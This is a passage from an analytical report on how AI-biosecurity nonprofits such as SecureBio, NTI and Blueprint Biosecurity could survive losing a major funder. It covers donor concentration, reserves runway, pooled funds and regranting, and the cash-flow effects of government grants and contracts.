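The index is 1 when a single donor provides all the income, and it falls toward zero as income spreads over more donors. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal donors that would produce the same score. Here that number is about 1.9, so the organization is slightly more dependent than one with two equal donors, even though it has three.

The concentration score depends on how an analyst groups income sources. Chikoto and colleagues give the example of two nonprofits with $100 of income each, one receiving $1, $49 and $50 from its three sources and the other $25, $25 and $50. If an analyst combines the first two sources, both nonprofits score 0.50. If the analyst counts all three separately, the first nonprofit scores 0.49 and the second 0.375. Using tax data on more than 100,000 US nonprofits, Chikoto and colleagues found that combining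 sources often hid or weakened the links between concentration and financial health.

Runway is the number of months an organization can keep spending at its present rate before its money runs out. If the largest donor stops at once, the invented organization loses $4.2 million a year, or $0.35 million a month:

$2 million ÷ $0.35 million a month = 5.7 months

This assumes that the other two donors keep paying. If all income stopped, the reserves would last four months. If closing properly would cost $0.5 million in final salaries and an unexpired lease, the organization has 4.3 months to decide whether to close, even with the other two donors still paying.

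### Runway in the three forms of exit

The same organization would have very different amounts of time in a planned exit, a collapse and a narrowing.

| What happens | Reserves available | Monthly gap | Time until the money runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest donor stops at once | $2 million | $0.35 million | 5.7 months |
| Planned exit with a year's notice at full funding | $2 million | $0.35 million after the first year | 17.7 months |
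| Collapse, with $1 million to repay | $1 million | $0.35 million | 2.9 months |
| Narrowing that removes 10 percent of the budget | $2 million | $0.05 million | 40 months |

A year's notice helps an organization more if it cuts its spending early. If it cuts by 20 percent immediately, it saves $1.2 million before the grants end. It then has $3.2 million to cover a smaller gap of $0.25 million a month, so it lasts almost 25 months from the notice. If it makes the same cut only when the grants end, it lasts 20 months. Early cuts help less if the donor restricts its final grants, because the organization may not be able to keep what it saves.

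Many of MacArthur's core grantees had up to three years to prepare and still struggled to replace its money, so even 25 months may not be enough.

In the collapse, setting aside $1 million in case of a clawback shortens the runway just as much as repaying it.

Reserves could cover the gap for forty months after a funder narrows its giving, but few boards would spend them all when cutting a tenth of the budget would close the gap. Most boards would probably end the work that the funder had dropped.

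### Why counting donors misleads

A second donor offers little protection if it is likely to leave at the same time as the first. Lenders have a similar problem when two borrowers might default together, and the formula they use also works for donors. *Efficient estimation of default correlation for multivariate jump-diffusion processes*, a paper on credit risk, gives it in a form equivalent to this:

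P(both leave) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two donors' chances of leaving in a given year, and ρ is the correlation between their exits. ρ is 0 if the exits are independent and 1 if the donors always leave together.

Suppose an organization has two donors, each with a 10 percent chance of leaving in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that both leave in the same year is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. If their decisions have a correlation of 0.5, that chance rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5 percent. In that case, if one donor leaves, the other has a 55 percent chance of leaving in the same year, compared with 10 percent without the correlation.

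When donors are correlated, the chance that at least one leaves falls from 19 percent to 14.5 percent. A grantee can therefore go longer without losing a donor and believe that its funding is safer than it is.

If one donor is much less likely to leave than another, the correlation between their exits is limited. *Correlation breakdown, copula credit default models and arbitrage* (2009) gives the general rule. If one donor has a 10 percent chance of leaving and the other has a 2 percent chance, the correlation can be at most about 0.43, because they cannot leave together more often than the steadier one leaves. Finding one very steady donor can therefore help more than finding several that all depend on the same industry.

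The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration. A grantee would struggle to estimate the true figure for its own donors, but it can ask where each donor's money comes from. If the invented organization's 20 percent donor were regranting money from its 70 percent donor, the real shares would be 90 and 10 percent. The index would be 0.82, equivalent to about 1.2 donors, and losing the larger source would leave 4.4 months of runway. Nuclear groups that counted Longview and the FTX Future Fund as separate donors in 2022 would have made this mistake.

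### What tax filings show about AI-biosecurity organizations

US nonprofits' public tax returns show their income, spending and assets but usually omit donors' names, so analysts have to find the donors in the returns of grant-making foundations. Grantable's *Securebio Inc*, a profile built from such returns, lists $4.6 million in grants to SecureBio from eight funders in 2023 and 2024. Good Ventures gave 42 percent of this, the Aphorism Foundation 25 percent and Founders Pledge 19 percent. The index for these eight funders is about 0.29, the same as if about 3.5 donors had given equal amounts.

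That makes SecureBio look much safer than the invented organization, but the list omits most of its money. SecureBio received $11.1 million in contributions over the two years, according to Impala's *SECUREBIO INC*, another profile based on tax filings. Good Ventures' share could be anywhere from 17 percent, if it gave none of the unlisted money, to 76 percent, if it gave all of it. At the top of that range, SecureBio would depend more on its main funder than the invented organization does.

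Open Philanthropy's $3.43 million grant for the Nucleic Acid Observatory does not appear on the list, perhaps because the money arrived in another year or by another route. If the money arrived in 2023 or 2024, Open Philanthropy's grants made up at least 48 percent of SecureBio's contributions. SecureBio earned about $326,000 from services in 2024, or 4 percent of its income, up from less than $19,000 in 2023. It received no government grants in either year.

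Grantable lists SecureBio's total assets in its 2024 filing as $8.5 million and its spending as $4.3 million, so at that rate SecureBio could have lasted at most 24 months without income. The real figure was probably lower, because total assets include equipment and money restricted to particular projects, and some may be needed to pay debts. For example, the filings record a $1.42 million grant from Good Ventures in 2023, which was Open Philanthropy's support for three years of research.

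Rising spending can also shorten an organization's runway. SecureBio's spending rose by 49 percent in 2024. If it rose at the same rate in 2025, the same assets would last only 16 months.

SecureBio's filings also suggest how exposed it was when FTX collapsed. Its 2022 filing lists $3.3 million in assets, enough for almost 14 months of spending at its 2023 rate. If that total included its $1.2 million award from the Future Fund, the assets without the award would have covered less than nine months. A new organization that is still hiring can survive such a loss more easily than it could a year later.

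NTI is older and much larger. Impala reports that NTI had net assets of $76.4 million in 2024 and spent $26.1 million that year. At that rate, its net assets would cover 35 months of spending if it could use all of them. It spent $6.4 million more than it received in 2024. NTI (2026) reports that individuals provided 47 percent of its 2025 revenue, foundations 31 percent, corporations 19 percent and governments 3 percent.

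This mix has the weakness that Chikoto and colleagues identified, even though it looks well spread. NTI names more than 100 donors without saying how much each gave, so one person could have supplied most of the money from individuals. Past grants were quite concentrated. Grantable's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Inc* lists $68.7 million in grants between 2019 and 2025, of which the Susan Thompson Buffett Foundation gave $21 million in three.

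NTI could probably survive the loss of a biosecurity donor. Its biosecurity program is less certain to survive, because it accounted for only $4.8 million of the $23.2 million NTI spent in 2025, and the board might close it rather than spend savings needed for nuclear work. A biosecurity team inside a larger organization should therefore estimate how long it could last using only the money that the team itself can count on.

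A single year's deficit is weak evidence of financial trouble. According to Lucido Data, Blueprint Biosecurity had $1.8 million in revenue and $3.1 million in expenses in 2024. It may have been running out of money or spending a grant from an earlier year. US accounting rules generally require a nonprofit to record an unconditional multi-year grant in full when the donor promises it, so the nonprofit can show a deficit in later years while it spends that grant.

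### Reserves among charities that closed

Green, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Financial Resilience, Income Dependence and Organisational Survival in UK Charities*, used accounts from 2010 to 2015 to compare 50 charities that had closed by 2015 with 103 that were still open. They measured reserves in months of income, dividing net assets by annual income and multiplying by 12. Among the charities that closed, 85 percent of those with average incomes above £1 million and 60 percent of the smaller ones had six months of reserves or less. Among the survivors, 45 percent had less than six months.

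On this measure, the hypothetical organization has four months of reserves, slightly less than the average of about five months for the large charities that closed. But thin reserves were also common among survivors, so they signal risk without showing that a charity will close. The researchers treated all assets as spendable, which makes every group look safer than it was. They also found the closed charities through news reports, so their sample may overrepresent dramatic failures.

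Green and colleagues found that charities that closed received 60 percent of their income from grants on average, compared with less than 25 percent for survivors. Once they accounted for the type of income, how concentrated a charity's income was no longer explained closure. This result should not reassure an organization with one large donor, because the researchers counted types of income, not individual donors. A charity with one grantmaker and a charity with ten would get the same concentration score if all their money came from grants. Most AI-biosecurity nonprofits depend heavily on grants, so they resemble the charities that closed more than those that survived.

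The International Seismological Centre, a charity, has a more cautious reserves policy. Its *Trustees' Report for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2025) sets a target of nine to twelve months' spending in unrestricted funds, so that work can continue after a large drop in funding while the trustees look for more. The invented organization would need $4.5 million to $6 million to meet that target, and would then last 13 to 17 months after losing its largest donor. If it saved 5 percent of its budget each year, it would take more than eight years to reach even $4.5 million.

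### Resignations and competition for the same money

Runway can grow even as an organization loses its ability to do its work. If staff resign soon after the announcement and spending drops by a fifth, the hypothetical organization's runway grows from 5.7 months to eight. A planned cut of the same size would extend the runway equally, but managers would have chosen which work to keep. The people who resign may be those a new donor would have wanted to fund, and those with the best offers elsewhere can leave first. An organization that expects this may need to spend some of its reserves on keeping a few essential staff, which shortens its runway but improves its chance of replacing the money.

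The calculation also leaves out competition from the departing donor's other grantees, which all approach the remaining donors at about the same time. Some of those donors may respond by giving smaller grants to more groups. If the invented organization's 20 percent donor halved its grant to support other groups, the runway after the largest donor's exit would fall to five months.

Organizations that lose the same donor may compete for the same replacement money. If ten organizations of this size lost a donor that provided 70 percent of their funding, they would need a total of $42 million a year to replace it. A new donor with $10 million a year could fully replace the lost grants of only two. Nuclear groups faced this kind of competition in the first round of Carnegie's consortium. An AI-biosecurity group should therefore ask how much its main donor gives to the whole field, as well as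 to the group itself.

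## More donors, pooled funds and regranting

The usual advice to an organization that depends on one funder is to diversify, which can mean three things: the organization finds more donors, the field attracts people who have never given to it, or more people with separate money decide independently what to fund. A group that has just lost its main funder needs the third most, because independent funders can still support it after another has declined.

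### More donors without more choices

Suppose ten people who have never funded biosecurity each put $500,000 into a pooled fund, in which one team grants out several donors' money. The team gives $1 million to a group that develops DNA-screening software. The field has gained ten donors, but the group would lose the support of all ten if the team lost interest. If each person had given the group $100,000 directly, it would lose the full $1 million only if all ten stopped giving.

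A fund can also have many evaluators but only one donor. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on AI and other threats to humanity's future, had twelve people evaluate applications, but all the money came from Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype. The evaluators can correct one another's mistakes, but having twelve of them doesn't protect grantees if Tallinn stops giving.

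A list of funders can also make an organization's funding look more diversified than it is. Grantable's *Blueprint Biosecurity* lists six funders of that nonprofit in 2024, with $915,000 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and $50,000 from Good Ventures. The community foundation holds accounts for many donors, and filings name the foundation, rather than those donors, as the giver. Open Philanthropy's *Blueprint Biosecurity General Support 2024* (2024) records a $900,000 grant to Blueprint. If that money went through the community foundation, which can't be confirmed from the filings, the share linked to Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures would rise from 3 percent of the listed total to about 60 percent.

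### How a pooled fund works

A donor to a pooled fund gives money to a host charity, and the fund's managers find projects, assess them and recommend grants. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists the factors its managers consider, including whether other donors are neglecting a project, how strong the organization is and whether the work could spread dangerous information. The donor doesn't have to spend time learning the field, but gives up the choice of grantees.

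Large donors often choose which grants to pay for instead of leaving that to a fund's managers. Founders Pledge publishes "advised" grants, which its fund managers find and assess but outside philanthropists pay for directly. One of these was $2.5 million to the Carnegie Endowment in January 2024. The fund's own grants in October 2026 were between $70,000 and $100,000. A fund manager's recommendation may therefore bring a grantee more money than a grant from the fund would.

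Staff time is the main burden of running a small pooled fund. In August 2022, Longview Philanthropy started a public fund for work on AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. According to Longview's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, more than 2,000 donors contributed and the fund granted more than $3.5 million, or roughly $1,750 per donor. Longview is now closing the fund because running it well takes sustained attention and Longview is better at advising major donors. The decision is reasonable for Longview, but it removes a source of money that did not depend on one person's wealth.

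Longview referred its donors to another pooled fund, Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund, which had given money to the Emerging Challenges Fund. If a donor had split a gift between the two funds to spread risk, some money from each half would have gone to the same managers.

A pooled fund can also lose its manager. The AI Safety Fund started in late 2023 with more than $10 million from four AI developers, three foundations and Tallinn. The Meridian Institute ran it until announcing in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the Frontier Model Forum took over. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million in awards to 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals. They include biosecurity work by SecureBio, the California Institute of Technology and Faculty AI. The fund had asked for proposals late the year before, so applicants waited at least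 half a year. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined research projects, so it will not help groups that need to cover running costs such as rent.

### How regranting works

Regranting, which the FTX Future Fund used to find projects quickly, adds people who can approve grants, but their budgets usually come from a donor already in the field.

Blueprint Biosecurity is a new example of regranting in biosecurity. GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter, reports that Coefficient Giving recommended a grant to Blueprint "for grantmaking". The same issue announced Blueprint's first call for proposals, on detecting pathogens without knowing which ones to look for. Applicants to Blueprint's *Pathogen Agnostic Biothreat Detection RFP* first submit an expression of interest of two or three pages.

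Coefficient Giving had placed sequencing outside its core priorities that spring. If its grant is paying for Blueprint's call, regranting has kept money available for work that the main program was less likely to fund. A detection group could then apply to a second team, but the money would still come from Coefficient Giving, and Blueprint's grantmaking budget would probably disappear if Coefficient Giving left biosecurity.

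The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a larger scheme called speculation grants. About 40 "speculators" have combined budgets of about $20 million, according to the fund's description as reproduced on Longterm Wiki. Tallinn's donations have funded those budgets, according to Granted AI's copy of the same material. Speculators can approve a request at any time of year, and most organizations receive the money within a month.

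The fund later adjusts each speculator's budget according to how well that person's grants score in its main evaluation process. This rewards good judgment, but also guessing what the main evaluators will like. An unusual biosecurity project may need someone willing to disagree with them.

Speculation grants can also be very small. SecureBio's 2025 grant was $20,000, less than two days of its spending at the 2024 rate. More importantly, a speculation grant guarantees an application a place in the main round. More than 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one, though this does not mean that most applicants get one.

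### Several recommenders and one donor

The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls its main round the S-Process, short for "simulation process". The fund's evaluators, called recommenders, each estimate how much good each further dollar would do at each organization. A recommender might value the first $300,000 for a screening group highly, value the next $300,000 half as much, and see no value in giving it more. The recommenders discuss and revise their estimates. Tallinn separately states how much he values giving each recommender more money to direct. Software combines these inputs and simulates many ways of dividing the money, and Tallinn can make final changes.

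Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that the fund recommended $34.33 million, well above the $10 million to $20 million it had expected to give. Three recommenders in a track about freedom directed almost $14 million, although the plan was for them to direct $2 million to $4 million. SecureBio's $754,000 came entirely from the six recommenders in the main track.

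Because the recommenders change every round, a group that did well once may face evaluators with different views a year later. The total also depends on Tallinn's decisions. The rounds listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* add up to about $42 million in 2023 and $24 million in 2024. The 2023 figure includes $9.62 million recommended by a separate program, Lightspeed Grants. Groups that applied to both programs were evaluated separately by each, but the money for both came from Tallinn.

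The S-Process is slow for an organization in trouble. Applications for the main round of 2026 closed on April 22, the fund expected to announce recommendations in September, and payments could arrive as late as December. An organization with less than six months of funding left could apply on the last day and run out of money before a successful grant arrived. The process also costs money to run. In 2024 the team behind it advertised for an engineer to work on its software at a salary of $250,000 to $350,000.

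Since 2025, the fund has made some awards as matching pledges, in which Tallinn adds to other people's donations at a set rate. If he pledges $500,000 at two dollars for every dollar raised, the grantee has to raise $250,000 elsewhere to collect the full amount. Applicants who accepted pledges got a boost in the evaluation. Matching pledges made up about $9.7 million, or 28 percent, of the 2025 total.

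The matching pledges are meant to attract new donors and make grantees more independent, and they may do so for a healthy organization. They are riskier for a group that has just lost its main funder, because if it cannot raise the outside money, it loses the match as well. SecureBio's award had no matching condition, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had one on only $38,000 of its $565,000.

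The S-Process has still shown that a second decision-maker with separate money can matter. In 2025 it recommended $1.3 million for Lightcone, which had lost support when Good Ventures narrowed its causes. Lightcone was better placed than most, though, because its head, Habryka, had helped design the speculation grants.

### The funds now active in biosecurity

Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit fund that works only on pandemic risks, is the closest thing to a specialist alternative to Coefficient Giving. In mid-2026 it reported supporting AI-biosecurity policy work at Johns Hopkins, NTI and RAND, as well as new tools and standards for screening DNA orders. It had also helped create BioTrust, a startup that checks who is using AI models. Sentinel Bio describes itself as independent, with donors from three continents who have no influence over its grants. A grantee can't easily tell whether those donors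 overlap with its other funders. Sentinel Bio also advises donors who pay grantees directly. Longterm Wiki's *Sentinel Bio Grant* records one such grant, of $1,076,000, to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

| Funder | Recent sum | Source of the money | Who chooses grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.9 million in 2025, mostly for AI | Jaan Tallinn | Twelve recommenders, then Tallinn |
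| Sentinel Bio | One advised grant of $1.1 million; total not given | Donors on three continents | Its own team |
| Founders Pledge | $295,960 for a 2026 project partly on AI-biosecurity | Company founders and other donors | Fund managers |
| Longview Philanthropy | More than $3.5 million since 2022; fund closing | More than 2,000 donors | Its own team |
| Frontier Model Forum | More than $5 million in one round | AI developers, foundations and Tallinn | The AI Safety Fund's reviewers |
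| Blueprint Biosecurity | Not given | At least partly Coefficient Giving | Its own team |

The table overstates the money available for biosecurity, because most of these funders support other work too. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* gives the best estimate for the largest of them. It sorted 89 recommended organizations based on their websites, and estimated that AI received 86 percent of the money and biosecurity about $2.5 million, or 7 percent. The low end of the biosecurity range, $2.25 million, equals the total awarded to SecureBio and SecureDNA, a screening project whose money also goes through SecureBio. Most of Tallinn's biosecurity giving that year therefore went to one charity.

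Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants so far in 2026 total about 60 times what Tallinn gave to biosecurity in 2025. Tallinn's entire 2025 round, including grants outside biosecurity, was less than a quarter of Coefficient Giving's total. If Coefficient Giving left, these funds could keep a few organizations going, but they could not sustain the field at its present size.

The people who make these decisions also know one another. Founders Pledge's guide to biological risks for donors named two outside experts, one of whom was Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, and they help funders share knowledge. But if Coefficient Giving finds a proposal weak, other funds may too, even those with entirely separate donors.

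### Hewlett and other established foundations

Foundations with their own endowments and advisers could bring more independence. The Hewlett Foundation, which had already left nuclear security and cyber policy, gave the University of Virginia $3.4 million on September 12, 2026, to study AI and biological risk. The grant is larger than Tallinn's estimated biosecurity giving for all of 2025.

UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* describes a study of whether an AI model's scores on tests of biological knowledge predict what a person can do with its help. The researchers will recruit about 150 students in biology and related fields to write or correct laboratory protocols, randomly assigning each student to use either a leading AI model or a web search. Signature Science, a company working with the university, will score the protocols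 and try to carry them out in a laboratory, without knowing which group wrote them. All the experiments will use harmless organisms and standard cell lines. The team will also test whether it can remove risky knowledge from a model without making the model less useful.

The design is clearly better than an exam, because a protocol that looks right on paper can fail in the laboratory. It will not test whether the students could do the work themselves, since trained staff will do it for them. The results could still affect other grantees' funding. If test scores predict little, donors may pay less for written tests of AI models and more for laboratory studies, which cost far more per result.

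Hewlett's grant is for a named project at a university, so a nonprofit that loses its general support could not use it. One such grant does not make Hewlett a replacement funder, but it shows that an established foundation can enter AI-biosecurity without joining the existing pooled funds.

MacArthur has also returned to a form of security funding with a much larger grant, awarding $100 million to Sentinel, an outbreak-detection program run by the Broad Institute and a Nigerian partner. The program has no connection to Sentinel Bio. It had lost millions of dollars in US government grants and cut staff before the award, according to Harvard Gazette (2025). The replacement money came through 100&Change, a competition that a biosecurity group cannot plan around winning. The program had also started with strong backers. Broad Institute's *Pandemic prevention system wins MacArthur Foundation’s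 100&Change award* lists Open Philanthropy, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation among the donors who had helped launch it through a shared funding project.

Few other established foundations have followed, partly because many see biosecurity as the government's job. Inside Philanthropy's *As the COVID Fight Continues, Who's Funding Surveillance for the Next Biological Threat?* (2021) described philanthropic support as scant even during the pandemic. The exceptions it listed were Open Philanthropy, Skoll and the Rockefeller Foundation, which had committed up to $150 million to an institute for preventing pandemics. Those efforts dealt with outbreaks in general, which are easier to explain to a board than the chance that someone uses an AI model to help cause one.

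Newcomers also have trouble judging proposals. Patel (2025), in slides for a talk on research funding, argues that new donors struggle to enter because funders do not share proposals or evaluations. Sharing is harder in biosecurity because an evaluation may describe a weakness that an attacker could use. Funding research responsibly also takes expertise. Funders that sign NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact*, a set of safety commitments, agree to appoint someone to review the risks of research before and after they fund it. A foundation making its first biology grant may have nobody who can do that.

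The Survival and Flourishing Fund has tried to lower this barrier. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists recommendations beyond what Tallinn was paying for, so that other donors could use its recommenders' work. Coefficient Giving's size may also discourage newcomers, as Hewlett's early grants reportedly did in cyber policy.

### The case against diversification

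Looking for more donors takes time from the work they are supposed to fund. In his slides, Patel claims that lead scientists spend more than 30 percent of their time raising money, and blames the lack of a common application form. That figure is for academic researchers and may not apply to nonprofits. Competition also wastes effort. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that a small grant program run by the blog Astral Codex Ten funded 42 of 654 applications.

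Much of this cost is avoidable. One application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund covers both a speculation grant and the main round. In 2026, Coefficient Giving limited its first form to 500 words, then spent one to two months investigating the projects it selected. A fundraiser costing $150,000 would take up 2.5 percent of a $6 million annual budget, a small expense if it brings in even one steady donor.

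Donors can also make conflicting demands. By default, the Survival and Flourishing Fund requires grantees to release software and other intellectual property openly. But a biosecurity group may have good reason to keep some of its work secret, such as tests that show how to get dangerous DNA past a screening system, and another donor may insist on secrecy. The fund allows exceptions, so a grantee that needs one should negotiate it before signing. A group with several donors faces more of these conflicts than a group with one, but it can more easily refuse a demand because no single donor controls it.

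The objection about small grants is more serious, as the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium shows. The consortium has more than 30 member organizations and writes standards for which sequences DNA companies should treat as dangerous. It is part of IBBIS, a Swiss nonprofit that works on biosecurity standards. In 2026 its support came from over $100,000 a year in membership fees, a Sentinel Bio grant that matches those fees, and core funding for IBBIS from Founders Pledge. Even so, it had only enough money to last until the end of the year.

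*Defining Dangerous DNA with the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium*, an appeal on Manifund, where donors choose projects, asks for between $162,500 and $539,800 for 2027. With the full amount, the consortium expects to have standards ready by mid-2027, in time for new screening laws. With $305,500, it expects them in late 2027, and the minimum would only keep its present work going. The appeal had received no bids. Sentinel Bio matches the consortium's membership fees, so a drop in fees also reduces Sentinel's contribution.

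More donors would not have solved this if each had given another small grant for a separate purpose. But some funders give larger, more flexible grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's awards in 2025 averaged about $386,000, and nearly all were for general support. A group with a choice of funders should focus on those that give flexible money, even if it ends up with fewer donors.

Finally, a group that replaces one expert donor with several generalists may lose good advice. A specialist funder can spot a weak experiment, introduce a grantee to a regulator or see that two groups are duplicating work. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists eleven team members, including researchers. Recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, by contrast, cover topics from AI policy to fertility and only have to skim each eligible application.

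This is a good reason to keep an expert funder, but not to rely on it alone, since a grantee can follow its advice while also taking money from other donors. If the expert funder leaves, its staff may join other funds. Tessa Alexanian, one of the screening consortium's leaders, is already moving to Sentinel Bio. The departing funder can also share its past evaluations with new donors, if grantees agree. Biosecurity evaluations would need more careful handling than those of the animal welfare groups that the Navigation Fund rescued, but sharing them could save a new donor months of work when grantees have the least time.

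## Government grants and contracts

Governments have far more money than any private fund a biosecurity group could turn to after losing its main donor. But they usually pay for specific work, and often only after it is done, so an award that would help a healthy organization grow can do little for one that is short of cash.

### Four kinds of award

US agencies fund nonprofits through four legal instruments. Suppose a group wants money to improve software that screens DNA orders. With a grant, the group proposes the project, and the agency supports it because the public would benefit. A cooperative agreement is similar, but agency staff take a substantial part in the work, for example by helping to choose the test sequences. With a procurement contract, the agency buys a defined product or service for its own use. An "other transaction" agreement is a negotiated deal that falls outside most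 of the usual rules. Agencies use these agreements mainly for research and prototypes.

| Instrument | Who sets the work | Who owns the results | When the money arrives | How the agency can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | The nonprofit, within a public program | Usually the nonprofit, though the government may use them | In advance, or after the nonprofit spends its own money | For a breach or, if the terms allow, a change in priorities |
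| Cooperative agreement | The nonprofit and agency staff | As for a grant | As for a grant | As for a grant |
| Procurement contract | The agency | Depends on the contract, but the agency often gets broad rights and may restrict release | After a monthly bill or accepted delivery | At any time, paying for work already done |
| Other transaction | Both sides, by negotiation | Negotiated | Often at agreed milestones | As negotiated |

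British and European bodies also use grants and service contracts, which differ in much the same way.

A contractor has less control over its methods than most grantees do. SecureBio's outbreak-detection team, then called the Nucleic Acid Observatory, sequences weekly samples from US military facilities for the company PHC Global. *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025) says that Illumina machines were generally better for this kind of work, at about $3 per billion base pairs against about $300 for Oxford Nanopore. The team still did some Nanopore sequencing for the contract. The client may have had good reasons, but a grant would probably have left the choice to the researchers.

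Other transactions give a nonprofit more room to negotiate, but a small biosecurity group is more likely to play a supporting role in one than to lead it. HHS's *Other Transaction Authority* (2020) is the text of a defense agreement with a medical research foundation, which qualified as a nonprofit research institution with a significant part in the project. According to HHS, the US Army has also signed an agreement with a consortium for medical defense research, so a group may have to join a consortium before it can compete. More recently, the company SafeTraces announced an agreement worth up to $39 million for sensors that detect health risks in indoor air. Its partners include Siemens, Stanford's medical school and the Metis Foundation.

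### From call to first payment

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. On August 13, 2024, it invited bids for help with chemistry and biology tests. DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024) set a value of £950,000 for twelve months' work and gave bidders one month to apply. Bidders had to pay their own costs, and DSIT could cancel without awarding anything.

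The department signed the contract on February 10, 2025, almost six months after the call and five months after bids closed. Bidders had to keep their offers open for only three months. DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025) names the winner as Deloitte, a large consulting firm that could easily keep staff employed while it waited.

The notices do not give the payment schedule. If the supplier billed after one month and the government took 30 days to pay, the first money would have arrived in April, eight months after the call. If the supplier first billed after a delivery at three months, the money would have arrived in June. The hypothetical organization with 5.7 months of runway would have run out of money before signing the contract.

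The United States took about four and a half months to reach a similar stage. *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (NIST, 2025) shows that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) first announced its plan on April 2, 2025. It made awards on August 14. In the first notice, NIST warned that it did not yet have the internal approvals that a new cost-cutting order required and could not make an award without them. Bidders therefore could not be sure that NIST would award any contract.

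Some agencies reduce the work that goes into an unsuccessful bid. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), for example, strongly encourages applicants to send a short white paper before a full proposal, so a small group can find out early whether the agency is interested.

Public money also brings accounting work. A US grantee has to track federal spending separately, document staff time and show that each cost was allowable. Under the federal grant rules that took effect in October 2024, a nonprofit that spends at least $1 million of federal award money in a year generally needs a special audit. A group used to one flexible private grant may have to hire a finance manager to comply.

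Overhead means shared costs such as rent, accounting and management. Under the same rules, a nonprofit without a negotiated rate can generally charge 15 percent of most direct costs for overhead. If a project has $1 million in eligible direct costs and the group's real overhead is 30 percent, the grant covers $150,000 of overhead and leaves private donors to pay the other $150,000. A nonprofit can negotiate a higher rate or include overhead in a fixed contract price, but it may lose the bid if its price is too high.

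### Why a new contract can shorten runway

Suppose the hypothetical organization wins a contract worth $1.2 million a year for work that costs $100,000 a month. It bills every three months, and the agency pays one month after each bill. Even if the contract covers every cost, the organization has to fund the work itself until the agency pays.

| Point in the contract | Total spent | Total received | Organization's own cash tied up |
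|---|---|---|---|
| End of month 3 | $300,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
| End of month 4, before payment | $400,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
| End of month 4, after payment | $400,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| End of month 7, before payment | $700,000 | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| End of month 7, after payment | $700,000 | $600,000 | $100,000 |

The organization needs up to $400,000 in cash to carry out a $1.2 million contract that nominally costs it nothing. A contract twice as large would require up to $800,000. If the agency disputed a bill and paid a month late on the $1.2 million contract, the organization would need another $100,000.

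If the organization starts this contract on the day it loses its largest donor, with $2 million in reserves and a shortfall of $350,000 a month, it runs out of money after 5.1 months, compared with 5.7 months without the contract. The money runs out sooner because hiring new staff for the contract raises the monthly cash loss to $450,000 until the agency pays.

The organization lasts longer, 6.6 months, if existing staff do the work, because their salaries are already in the budget. If the agency paid as the money was spent, the organization would last eight months.

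Monthly billing would halve the cash tied up, to $200,000. An advance could remove the problem, and so could a loan from a private donor, which the grantee would repay when the agency paid. Such a loan may be a cheap way for a donor planning its exit to help a grantee that has already won public work.

### Awards for testing AI models

AISI's earliest biology award in the UK procurement records dates from January 2024, when DSIT gave £235,084 to FutureHouse, a San Francisco research nonprofit, to test what AI models can do in biology with access to other tools (DSIT, 2024). DSIT held no competition because it considered FutureHouse the only possible supplier. In July, Deloitte beat three other bidders for a £400,000 contract to build automated tests, according to DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024). Deloitte also won the later £950,000 contract, bringing its share of the money in the three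 awards to 85 percent. It planned to pass on 9 percent of the larger contract, about £86,000, to subcontractors for laboratory studies.

Specialist groups can also get money from AISI in other ways. AISI hired a company called Smarter Society for £2.3 million to administer a fund for outside tests between October 2024 and March 2025 (AISI 2025). The sum probably included money for the people who wrote the tests. AISI says its Challenge Fund offers research grants of £50,000 to £200,000 per project. A nonprofit can win much more, at least outside biology. Rethink Priorities' British company holds a £5 million contract with AISI for work on AI models' cyber abilities and capacity to act autonomously.

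In the United States, NIST chose five suppliers in August 2025: SecureBio, Deloitte, the research organization Battelle and two smaller firms, Frontier Design Group and Signature Science. Their basic ordering agreements set the terms for future orders but do not guarantee any. NIST set a ceiling of $3 million and an initial term of one year, with options for four more. *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*, a page from the contract-tracking service Federal Compass, lists $331,800 in commitments to SecureBio, 11 percent of the ceiling. That would have covered about four weeks of SecureBio's spending at its 2024 rate.

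The European Commission offers a longer commitment. In February 2026, SecureBio (2026) announced three years of work for the AI Office, which enforces parts of the EU's AI Act. SecureBio will supply existing tests, develop new ones, compare AI models with human experts and help build a system for running the tests. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, leads the consortium doing this work (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). SecureBio and SaferAI are partners, and three other organizations are subcontractors.

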